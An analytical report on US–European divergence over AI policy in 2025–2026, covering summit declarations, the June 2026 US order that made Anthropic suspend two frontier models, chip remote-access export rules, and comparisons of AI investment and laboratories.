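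European support was not complete either. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 countries that eventually endorsed the text, but Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia are not among them. Several people at the summit told Reuters that tensions between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Poland and the Baltic states border Russia and rely heavily on American protection, so they may have wanted to avoid annoying Washington. However, Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both signed.

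The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, accepted much of the American description of the problem. He said Russia and China were moving very fast, which made it urgent for Europeans to develop military AI. But he thought their speed also made it more urgent to work on responsible use. Hegseth starts from a similar worry about rivals but concludes that the Pentagon should remove barriers.

### A declaration everyone could sign in India

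Two weeks later, the next general AI summit took place in New Delhi. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, led the American delegation and told the audience, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He complained that too many international meetings still had "a general atmosphere of fear".

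The United States then signed the summit's declaration, along with Britain, China, Russia and every member of the EU. The wording made this broad agreement possible. In the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, the signatories mostly "take note" of voluntary platforms and guidelines. The declaration omits the words "safety", "governance" and "human rights", all of which appear in the Paris statement. An AFP report in Daily Sabah (2026) observed that it contained no concrete commitments.

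Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that Washington may support voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing formal global governance. That is true, but the text in Spain was also non-binding. The Delhi declaration was easier to sign because it contained almost no commitments for armies or AI companies.

Kratsios also adopted the word "sovereignty", using "real AI sovereignty" to mean that a country owns and uses the best technology available, which he considered American. "They build it; it's yours," he said of data centres that American companies could build abroad. He promised that the United States would help partner countries fit their own companies into American systems, and denied wanting to lock customers in. But his offer would not protect Europeans if their access to models or updates were cut off.

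| Summit | United States | Britain | China | EU members | Countries in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, February 2025 | No | No | Yes | 27 of 27 | 58 |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | No | Yes | No | 22 of 27 | 45 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 27 of 27 | 87 |

The governments agreed on a text in Delhi only after leaving out most of what had divided them. The number of signatures no longer showed a gap between the two sides by the end of February 2026, but the content of the text is a better measure of how much they agreed.

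Britain probably did want more on security when it refused to sign in Paris in 2025, but it probably also did not want to sign a text that the new American government disliked. It did not hold every declaration to the standard it set in Paris, because it signed the Indian one, which is vaguer about governance and has little on national security. But it was not simply following Washington either. The whole EU signed in Paris without Britain, and Britain signed the Spanish text in A Coruña without the United States.

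### What became of the channels

The TTC faded without formally ending. By May 2025, the French think tank Institut Montaigne was calling it "effectively dormant", according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Can Still Seek Export Control Cooperation With US Despite ‘Dormant’ TTC* (2025).

The Commission tried to find a replacement, and on 1 April 2026 it announced that it was in talks with Washington about a new dialogue on digital technologies and markets (Agence Europe's *European Commission and Washington to launch dialogue to strengthen cooperation*). Crofts and Hirst (2026) reported in *EU says US tech talks will ‘clarify’ approach not meddle in enforcement* that the forum would "clarify" disputed policies, but that the two sides would not use it to decide enforcement cases together. In May the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) said it looked forward to working with policymakers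 on both sides so that the dialogue would produce practical results.

Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, told Euronews at the end of April that Washington had little interest in reviving the TTC. He said the Americans did not seem to want a "formal structure" and preferred direct talks on specific issues. Such talks can be quicker, and they suit the side with more to offer or threaten. A standing council gives officials a regular occasion to raise a problem before it becomes a dispute, but having the TTC did not stop Biden from restricting chip exports to much of Europe.

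Washington did propose other forms of cooperation. In June 2026 it offered the EU a strategic partnership on AI directed against China, according to *США запропонували Євросоюзу створити альянс у сфері ШІ для боротьби проти Китаю* on the Ukrainian business site Delo.ua. In November, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that Europeans were reluctant to go along with Trump's plans for a stronger US-led alliance. Both sides were open to cooperation, but Brussels wanted a place to discuss rules and markets, Washington wanted a coalition against China, and neither was eager to join the other's forum.

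The Trump administration is willing to use some formal channels. In September 2026 it sought an AI dialogue with Beijing (Euronews, *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns*, 2026), and then agreed to set up the incident channel. Rivals need a hotline more than allies do, but allies may still notice that Washington offered Beijing one while showing little interest in the TTC.

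The network of safety institutes lasted better. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One of its new tasks was to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation, even though it was also supposed to cooperate with foreign regulators. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator and the United States still a member.

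The network probably survived because its work is technical. American and French engineers can compare ways of testing whether a model helps hackers, even if they disagree about what the law should require. But the network does not include the American security agencies, and NSPM-11 has since given those agencies a larger role in testing.

Allies also built channels without the United States. On 7 December 2025 the EU and Canada held the first meeting of a new digital council and signed a memorandum on AI, according to EEAS's *EU–Canada Digital Partnership Council*. Their plans include cooperation on supercomputers and AI factories. This is a small step compared with the TTC, since neither partner has a leading AI laboratory or makes the most advanced chips.

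### Who moved?

The Estonian think tank ICDS argued in November 2026 that Washington had abandoned concerns that Europe still held. This is largely right about military AI. In 2026, most European allies signed the same kind of text on military AI they had signed in 2023 and 2024. The United States, which had done more than anyone to promote such texts, stopped signing them.

But European leaders were already turning from rules towards industrial policy before Vance spoke. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness came out in September 2024, and von der Leyen launched the InvestAI programme at the Paris summit. Just after the summit, the Commission withdrew its proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim damages. CEPA thought the EU was also simplifying its AI Act, partly to appease the Americans and partly to become more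 competitive.

By 2026 European officials were playing down the disagreement over rules. Euronews reported in April that the EU had begun to stress cooperation more than fines on technology companies. In September Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, argued that the United States was arriving at similar protections through its courts and state laws (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). She has an interest in saying so because it makes European law look less unusual.

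Mark Scott (2026) came to a similar view in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust* after running workshops on the subject. He thinks the two sides are gradually moving closer on AI governance and children's online safety even as they trust each other less. If he is right, comparing only their policies would miss the larger change, which is the decline in trust.

European leaders have also changed the order in which they discuss AI. In November 2026 they met in Dublin for their first in-depth discussion of the technology, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). António Costa, who chairs their meetings, called for faster adoption, fewer critical dependencies and more investment. Von der Leyen now planned seven AI gigafactories instead of five, and estimated that Europe's wider ambitions for technological sovereignty would require at least €500 billion. The leaders also discussed safety,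 and Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation, but they will not discuss safety again until February 2027.

Vance and Kratsios would have agreed with much of this, especially the emphasis on adoption. The two sides' priorities have become more alike in one way, since both now talk more about growth than they did at Bletchley, but they have moved apart over whose technology should provide it. An American company can keep its European customers by obeying European rules, but it loses them if they switch to a European supplier. Europe's turn to industrial policy could therefore cause more friction with Washington than its regulations did.

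Many Europeans still hope to avoid that choice. Blockmans (2026), in *Tech tightrope. Elements for a positive transatlantic agenda*, looks for ways the EU could gain technological sovereignty in cooperation with the United States. In June 2026, five days after that month's access order, von der Leyen told the G7 that Europe and the United States had to be "strong partners" in AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*.

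## What did the June 2026 cut-off of US models show?

On the day von der Leyen called for a strong partnership, no customer in Europe or the United States could use Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using them, and the company had responded by switching them off for everyone.

### The EU agency's wait for Mythos

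Europeans were already arguing with Anthropic about access before Washington intervened. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws better than most human experts. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but, through Project Glasswing, let selected organisations use it to find and repair flaws in important software. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that 200 institutions in 15 countries had access by June.

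At first, only a few countries, including Britain, could run their own evaluations, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*. EU institutions had no access, although Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use daily. The Next Web describes weeks of pressure from euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states.

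Anthropic also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying the EU would "ensure to receive, if needed" access to Mythos once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August.

Anthropic gave way before then, when it met Commission officials in San Francisco on 29 May and offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. The two sides had settled very little, although the German Marshall Fund (GMF) calls the result an agreement. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* cites an ENISA official who confirmed that the agency did not yet have access, and Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source who said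 the terms were still open. ENISA therefore had only a promise of access to lose when the American order came two weeks later.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and went to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

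Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday. The letter required the company to suspend all access by foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic complied the same day, and its older models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

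The government reversed the order in stages. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, exempted "certain trusted partners" from the ban on Mythos 5. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models.

| From | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | None | None |
| 26 June | None | Approved US organisations |
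| 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations |

*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also promised to give designated US agencies expanded early access to its most powerful models, and to provide staff and computing power to help test them. Its announcement contains no similar promise to an allied government.

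### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the order took effect at once and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The letter did not order a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out.

An engineering firm in Ohio might use planning software with Fable 5 built in. The software sends each question to Anthropic under the software maker's account. Anthropic can see which account is paying, but not whether the engineer who typed the question is American or Canadian. Some questions come from automated agents.

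Blocking users by location would not have solved this. US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". A block on foreign internet addresses would have let the Canadian engineer in Ohio through and cut off an American in Berlin. Anthropic would have had to check the passports of a very large number of people, including staff at companies it served only through other companies' software.

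Lutnick's exemption avoided the problem by approving organisations instead of individuals. It also covered the partners' foreign employees, so from 26 June a Polish engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5, but the Polish government's cyber experts could not.

### What was the reason?

Commerce did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the department sent it. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One is a power to place interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other covers goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

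Commerce claimed its authority on these grounds, but Anthropic says the letter gave no details about what had alarmed officials. The company's understanding was that they had learned of a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

Accounts differ on how they learned of it. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked the order to a post on X two days earlier. Anthropic later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Claude. That fits press reports, cited by Mayer Brown, that an American company had taken its concerns to senior officials.

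Anthropic said the problem was minor and that every other model it tested could produce the most worrying result in the report. It had an interest in saying so, and it ran these tests itself. But it also said that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Lutnick's explanation for lifting the controls was vague. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes him as saying the government had worked with Anthropic to "strengthen America's leadership in AI".

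The legal case for the order was weak in several places. The Commerce Department had said in three opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely through the cloud is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. The law firm Mayer Brown infers that Congress thought the department did not yet have this power. The firm also finds no precedent for using a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

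### How the allies reacted

Allied governments mostly asked to regain access. At the G7 summit in France, during the shutdown, leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. A White House official said that Trump's team had "an open line of communication with our allies". At a working lunch during the summit, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition that would share access to advanced models and keep chips from adversaries, according to GMF.

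Within a week of the order, more than 100 senior cyber experts from the United States and allied countries signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions. GMF reports that leading figures called the decision self-defeating because it pushed allies away and weakened their common defences. It adds that American and European cyber specialists still trusted each other after years of joint work, so the damage was mostly political.

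Some European politicians were more alarmed. Sergey Lagodinsky, a vice chair of the Greens in the European Parliament, wrote in a Euronews opinion piece, *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026), that Europe was becoming "a digital colony between two AI empires". He called for a smarter strategy of cooperation. Four days after the order, France announced its long-planned move away from Palantir.

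The Trump administration was unapologetic. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that officials criticised Europe for lacking a strong AI industry of its own. European advocates of sovereignty make the same criticism, but the administration's 2025 Action Plan had asked allies to build on American technology.

By the time NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 July, Fable 5 was available again and the argument was about Mythos 5, which Washington still reserved for approved American organisations. Stanciuc notes that US agencies, including the National Security Agency, had been testing Mythos for cyber defence and digital espionage. Allies without access could not use the model to search their own networks for flaws.

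The cut-off is a problem for Estonian ambassador Helen Popp's argument that allies can match their adversaries if they move first, because allies can't move first with models they aren't allowed to use. The summit declaration did not mention the dispute.

### Did Washington show that it can switch off its allies?

The cut-off showed that the US government has the power to deny its allies access to American models. A single letter from one department ended every foreign user's access to the two models within hours, with no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the letter barred its foreign staff too.

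The June order is poor evidence of whether Washington would use this power to put pressure on allies. It applied to British and Chinese users alike, Americans lost the models too, and there is no sign that Washington asked any European government for a concession. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so a European hospital using one would not have been affected.

The events after 26 June are better evidence. When the US government had to decide who would get Mythos 5 back first, it chose American organisations, and allied agencies had to wait. Most governments would probably protect their own power grids first. This should worry allies, because it means even a friendly supplier will put them second when access is scarce or risky.

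### Was it a security measure?

Washington's defenders can point out that the order was short-lived and ended after Anthropic improved the safeguards. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to release its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first. That counts against the suspicion that officials were punishing Anthropic for its recent dispute with the Pentagon. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, nevertheless describes the outcome as a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

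Nationality is a poor predictor of who will misuse a model. Under the letter's terms, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a Dutch hospital had to lose access. If the model was dangerous, a sensible order would have required fixing it or withdrawing it for everyone.

The best explanation may be that Commerce had no law that let it order this. Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government. Export law gave Commerce a way to act within a day, but that law deals with foreigners, so the order did too. Mayer Brown similarly writes that Commerce used the tools at its disposal. If this explanation is right, the order was a real security measure issued under an unsuitable law, and it affected allies by accident. That could happen again, because the law has not changed.

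### Was it an own goal?

American suppliers sell reliability as well as performance, and the order damaged their reputation for reliability. Greenberg Traurig told companies to identify which of their systems depended on Fable 5, prepare to reroute them, and be ready for similar controls on other frontier models. A customer that has done this work can also leave its American supplier more easily, and it could turn to Chinese open-weight models, which the US government cannot switch off.

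However, critics have shown only that customers had a reason to leave, not that many did. ENISA kept negotiating for Mythos 5 after the cut-off and accepted it in September. No alternative was as good for the most demanding cyber work, and customers who need that quality will put up with an unreliable supplier. The loss of customers is likely to be larger where a cheaper model is good enough, as it is for most office work.

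### Why each side saw a different event

People who believe in a race with China judge the order by its effect on America's lead, but they can reach opposite conclusions depending on how they define that lead. Those who define it as capabilities that China doesn't have can argue that keeping a hacking tool away from Chinese intelligence was worth 18 days without foreign customers. Those who define it as market share, as the Action Plan does, can object that the order gave foreign customers a reason to try Chinese models. The open letter came from people worried about common defence, but its demand also suited American companies that wanted to sell abroad.

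A government concerned with sovereignty cares much less about how long the shutdown lasted or why it was ordered than about whether somebody else can cut off a system it needs. The order showed that this was possible. Trump had raised the same concern a week earlier with Anthropic in mind, when he demanded in NSPM-11 that no company or adversary be able to switch off AI that American forces depend on. Europeans were soon worried that Trump could cut off AI they depended on.

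The responsible-use framing raises questions about procedure, such as who tested the model, what they found and who could check the decision. Anthropic objected on these grounds. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An allied government could accept an occasional cut-off under such a process more easily than one ordered in an unpublished letter. But a fair process would not satisfy a government that wants sovereignty, because a hospital could still lose its system even if the decision was well reasoned.

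### Who had access by the end of 2026

In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, more than three months after Anthropic's offer. The agency is allowed to use it only for defence and did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine.

Washington was only partly to blame for the delay, since the export controls lasted 18 days and Anthropic and the Commission spent months negotiating the scope of access. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which also has strong cyber capabilities, within about a week of its release on 3 September. So by autumn an EU agency could test a leading American model quickly if the company was willing. However, Axios noted in July that the Commerce Department retained the power to withdraw access.

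In November, Commerce used export controls again, this time on chips. Companies in China that could not buy the most advanced American chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November and is meant to stop this. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually states that the Treasury and the National Security Council had the rule written.

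The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, "wherever located", if the sender knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, above all China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip power. Nvidia's H100 chip scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

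If a data centre in an allied country such as Finland rents 5,000 H100s to German carmakers, the new licence requirement does not apply, even if the carmakers train a frontier model. The requirement does apply if the data centre rents 1,000 H100s to the European branch of a Chinese AI company. A data centre that already had such a customer has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, or it risks being unable to buy more chips. Renting chips to run an online shop's recommendations is exempt.

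The rule therefore lets allies use American chips freely but requires their companies to help enforce American policy. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers. Commerce also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the export-control system, with no exception for allies. It imposes a general licence requirement on five countries where it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. None of them is in NATO, but the Commerce Secretary can add other countries.

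Allies also gained from the rule, which formally repeals Biden's diffusion rule, including an export control on model weights that Commerce had never enforced.

Unlike the June letter, the November rule separates allies from adversaries, and Commerce published it for comment. This supports the view that the June order covered allies because officials were in a hurry. Another such order is still possible, because the November rule covers chips, not the use of models.

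Congress may soon make such an order easier to defend in court through the Remote Access Security Act, which the Senate had not passed as of early December. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary first published in Fortune, urges senators to pass it because the November rule controls the chips but not their rental. The bill's supporters have China in mind, but it would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled technology in general, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). If the bill became law and courts accepted that an AI model is controlled technology, Commerce could cut off an ally's access with much less legal risk than it took in June.

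## Do laboratories and money explain the gap?

The Commerce Department could cut off foreign users in June 2026 because the companies with the best models are American. Europe has no such company and much less money to create one. Perhaps this difference in companies and money explains why the two sides describe frontier AI differently.

An American president can plausibly promise that the United States will have the world's best models, but the same promise from a Dutch prime minister about the Netherlands would not be credible. The prime minister would do better to ask how the Dutch can use, check or replace models that others build.

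American officials are also closer to the people who build AI. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, came to the White House from venture capital, and the heads of the biggest AI companies met Trump there in September 2026. European ministers mostly deal with these companies as their customers or regulators.

The companies have a commercial reason to talk about a race. If voters believe that China will take the lead as soon as American firms slow down, any law that slows those firms looks dangerous.

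If laboratories and money explain the gap, we should expect countries with strong laboratories to talk more about winning, and countries without them to talk more about careful use and dependence.

### How large is the gap?

European politicians and journalists often quote a count of 40 American AI models, 15 Chinese and three European. *AI power play* (Batista Cabanas and Heinz, 2026) quoted it in January 2026, but the figures are for 2024. For 2025, Stanford University's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China and two from Europe, one British and one French. These counts can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because researchers keep adding older models to the database behind them. On the revised figures, every major region released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024.

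"Notable" is also a loose standard. A model can qualify if it advances the state of the art or if researchers often cite it, so a small university model may count as much as one that cost a billion dollars to train.

Compute is a better guide to who can work at the frontier. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the American research group Epoch AI, puts 72 per cent of the AI compute installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Other estimates of China's share range from 5 to 11 per cent. The 5 per cent figure, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), covers what Chinese companies own and excludes smuggled chips. The 11 per cent figure, which Europe 2031 uses, measures electricity instead of performance, which raises China's share because Chinese chips need more power for the same work.

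| Measure | United States | China | Europe | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 2 | Stanford HAI |
| Share of world AI compute | 72% | about 10% | about 5% | Epoch AI; Europe 2031 for Europe |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | $20.9 billion | Stanford HAI |
| Generative AI's part of that investment | $163.6 billion | $1.5 billion | $3.2 billion | Stanford HAI |
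| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 1,953 | 161 | 639 | Stanford HAI |

American companies also own most of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their share is close to the share located in the United States only by coincidence, since an Amazon data centre in Spain counts towards the first but not the second.

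Europe attracted more private AI money than China in 2025 and funded about four times as many new companies, but it released two notable models, while China released 30. Part of the mismatch arises because the investment figures cover only start-ups. They exclude what large companies spend from their own revenue, and Alibaba alone released 11 of China's models. They also exclude Chinese state investment funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

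European investors also put a smaller share of their private AI money into generative AI, about 15 per cent compared with 57 per cent in the United States. So Europe's shortage of frontier models partly reflects how investors used their money.

### InvestAI and four American companies

People often compare the EU's InvestAI programme, which aims to raise €200 billion over several years, with the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Capital spending is what a company pays for lasting assets such as buildings and machines.

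The four companies' October forecasts for 2026 spending total $720 billion to $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Many writers still put the total at about $650 billion, which was roughly the companies' plan in January.

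InvestAI's €200 billion target is $230 billion at an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro. If the EU raises it over five years, that is $46 billion a year, about a sixteenth of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026. The companies spent more than $210 billion between July and September. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the InvestAI target in about 100 days.

The size of the two economies explains very little of this difference. When the forecast was still $670 billion, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace put it at about 2 per cent of American GDP. InvestAI's $46 billion a year is roughly 0.2 per cent of EU GDP.

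The comparison is unfair to Europe in some respects. InvestAI is one programme, and national governments and private companies also spend on AI in Europe. The American totals cover everything the four companies build, including Amazon's warehouses, some of it outside the United States. Microsoft, for example, has announced $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India.

In other respects, the comparison makes Europe look stronger than it is. InvestAI's €200 billion is a target, whereas the four companies had already spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. Their total also excludes SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI and plans to invest up to $88 billion this year. Much of any money that InvestAI raises will probably go to Nvidia, an American company, because European data centres mostly run on its chips.

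The comparison is also between a public programme and private companies, which answer to investors. Four of the five companies, counting SpaceX, spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter of 2026. On 30 October, worries about this spending helped reduce the value of the companies in the Nasdaq 100 by more than $1 trillion. If investors lose patience, the companies can scale back their plans for next year, and the White House could do little to stop them.

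But the Commerce Department can still decide who uses the models produced in these data centres, as it did in June. Washington therefore gets much of the strategic benefit of investment it neither funds nor directs. American politicians can promise to win the race without asking taxpayers for the money, whereas European politicians would have to find the money before they could make the same promise.

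### The Pentagon's AI budget

The Pentagon has recently begun to request large sums of its own. MeriTalk reports that it requested $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, including $46 billion for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal". DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* gives $29.5 billion for what appears to be the same project. The $46 billion figure may cover more years or items.

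The Pentagon wants to spend this money on secure data centres and supercomputers that the government would own. Although the United States has the most AI companies, its armed forces do not want to rent everything from them.

The Pentagon separately requested $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027 for the group in charge of drones and other autonomous weapons, according to Breaking Defense (2026). That is about 240 times the $225.9 million the group received in fiscal 2026.

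Congress may never approve much of this money. Only $1 billion of the drone request is in the Pentagon's regular budget. The rest depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said in late November that Congress was "out of time" for such a bill. The administration had hoped to get $350 billion for defence through reconciliation. The Senate's regular defence bill funds nearly $69 billion of that amount, with munitions and missile defence among its main priorities, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*.

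European military AI budgets are much smaller than America's. Britain's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and Project FRONTIER share £200 million, while the Pentagon's regular budget alone includes $1 billion for autonomous weapons, several times as much.

The gap in past public spending is smaller. According to Stanford HAI, European governments awarded $3.7 billion in civilian and military AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, including $1.6 billion from Britain, $505 million from Germany and $320 million from France. The American figure is $20.4 billion, which also includes grants. The ratio is less than six to one, compared with about 14 to one for private investment in 2025. The periods differ, but the American advantage seems to have come mainly from investors.

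### What the companies told Washington

In early 2025 the White House invited advice on its AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) shows how two leading companies invoked China in their replies. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google described a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome".

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the argument behind such statements the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its premise is that every month gained on a rival does more for national security than regulators could do by preventing any danger.

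Suppose a state legislature wants AI companies to test each new model for three months before releasing it. A company that complained about the cost would look as if it were only protecting its profits. If it warns instead that China will gain three months, its interest and the country's appear to be the same, and a legislator who supports the tests has to explain why she isn't worried about China.

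This argument was influential in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, though it did not become law. The ban's supporters warned that the United States would lose the race to China without it.

Invoking competition with China helps AI companies less in Europe, because few Europeans expect their own laboratories to beat China. The companies can threaten to leave instead. Abiri cites a 2023 Reuters report in which OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if its rules were too strict.

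Abiri believes the Regulation Sacrifice persists because it suits companies that want to avoid oversight and politicians who want a simple story. The submissions are good evidence that companies use the argument, but they don't show that it changed any official's mind. Many officials already believed in the race when OpenAI and Google sent theirs in March 2025. The Biden administration had restricted chip exports to China in 2022, and the congressional commission had called for its Manhattan Project in November 2024.

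Trump has been harder to persuade when the companies have wanted something else. When their chief executives disagreed in September 2026 about whether to slow down, he took the advice that matched what he already thought.

The race has also hurt some of the companies. Export controls have cost Nvidia sales in China, and the June access order took Anthropic's two newest models off the market. A company that promoted the race to keep the government out of its business would not have wanted either measure.

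Lobbying may still explain why talk of a race with China so often becomes an argument against regulation in Washington. Someone who feared China could just as easily conclude that the government should test every frontier model before foreign spies get hold of it. Biden's memorandum was a step in that direction, but its tests were voluntary. The companies had good reason to oppose regulation, and they argued against it while a new administration was writing its plan.

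### Britain hosts a laboratory it doesn't own

Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google has owned it since 2014. Stanford HAI lists DeepMind's models under Google when it counts by organisation. When it counts by country, it credits a model to any country where at least one author's institution is based, which gave Britain only one notable model in 2025.

Britain is otherwise the strongest AI country in Europe. It attracted $5.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025, more than any country except the United States and China, and 172 of its AI companies received their first funding, slightly more than in China.

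Britain has a laboratory in its capital, and its ministers sound more American than other Europeans, with phrases such as "tempo dominance" and "urgent and decisive step change". But the government's stated aim for its Sovereign AI Unit is to secure a stake in frontier AI, not to lead the world in it. Hosting a laboratory therefore does not seem enough to make ministers promise to win the AI race. Their more modest aim makes sense if owning a laboratory matters more than hosting one.

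In June, a letter from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to shut out its own foreign employees. If Commerce sent Google a similar letter, and American law applied to a model developed partly in London, some of DeepMind's British researchers might lose access to their own work, and the British government could not restore it.

Regular contact with laboratories can push a government towards caution as easily as towards racing, because people who talk to AI researchers every day also hear about the risks. British officials have worked closely with the leading companies since the Bletchley summit, and the main product of this contact has been the AI Security Institute, which looks for dangers in new models.

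### France has a laboratory, but a small one

If having a domestic laboratory matters, we would expect France to be more ambitious than its neighbours and less keen on strict rules for AI companies, and to some extent it is both. Sébastien Lecornu announced the goal of a top-three place in military AI, which few other European ministers could have done credibly.

French policy on regulation supports the same conclusion. In November 2023, during the last weeks of negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation instead of binding rules for general-purpose models. Mistral had been lobbying for lighter rules, and Germany had its own model company, Aleph Alpha. The three governments wanted European companies to have a chance against American ones, which was reason enough for their position without a race with China.

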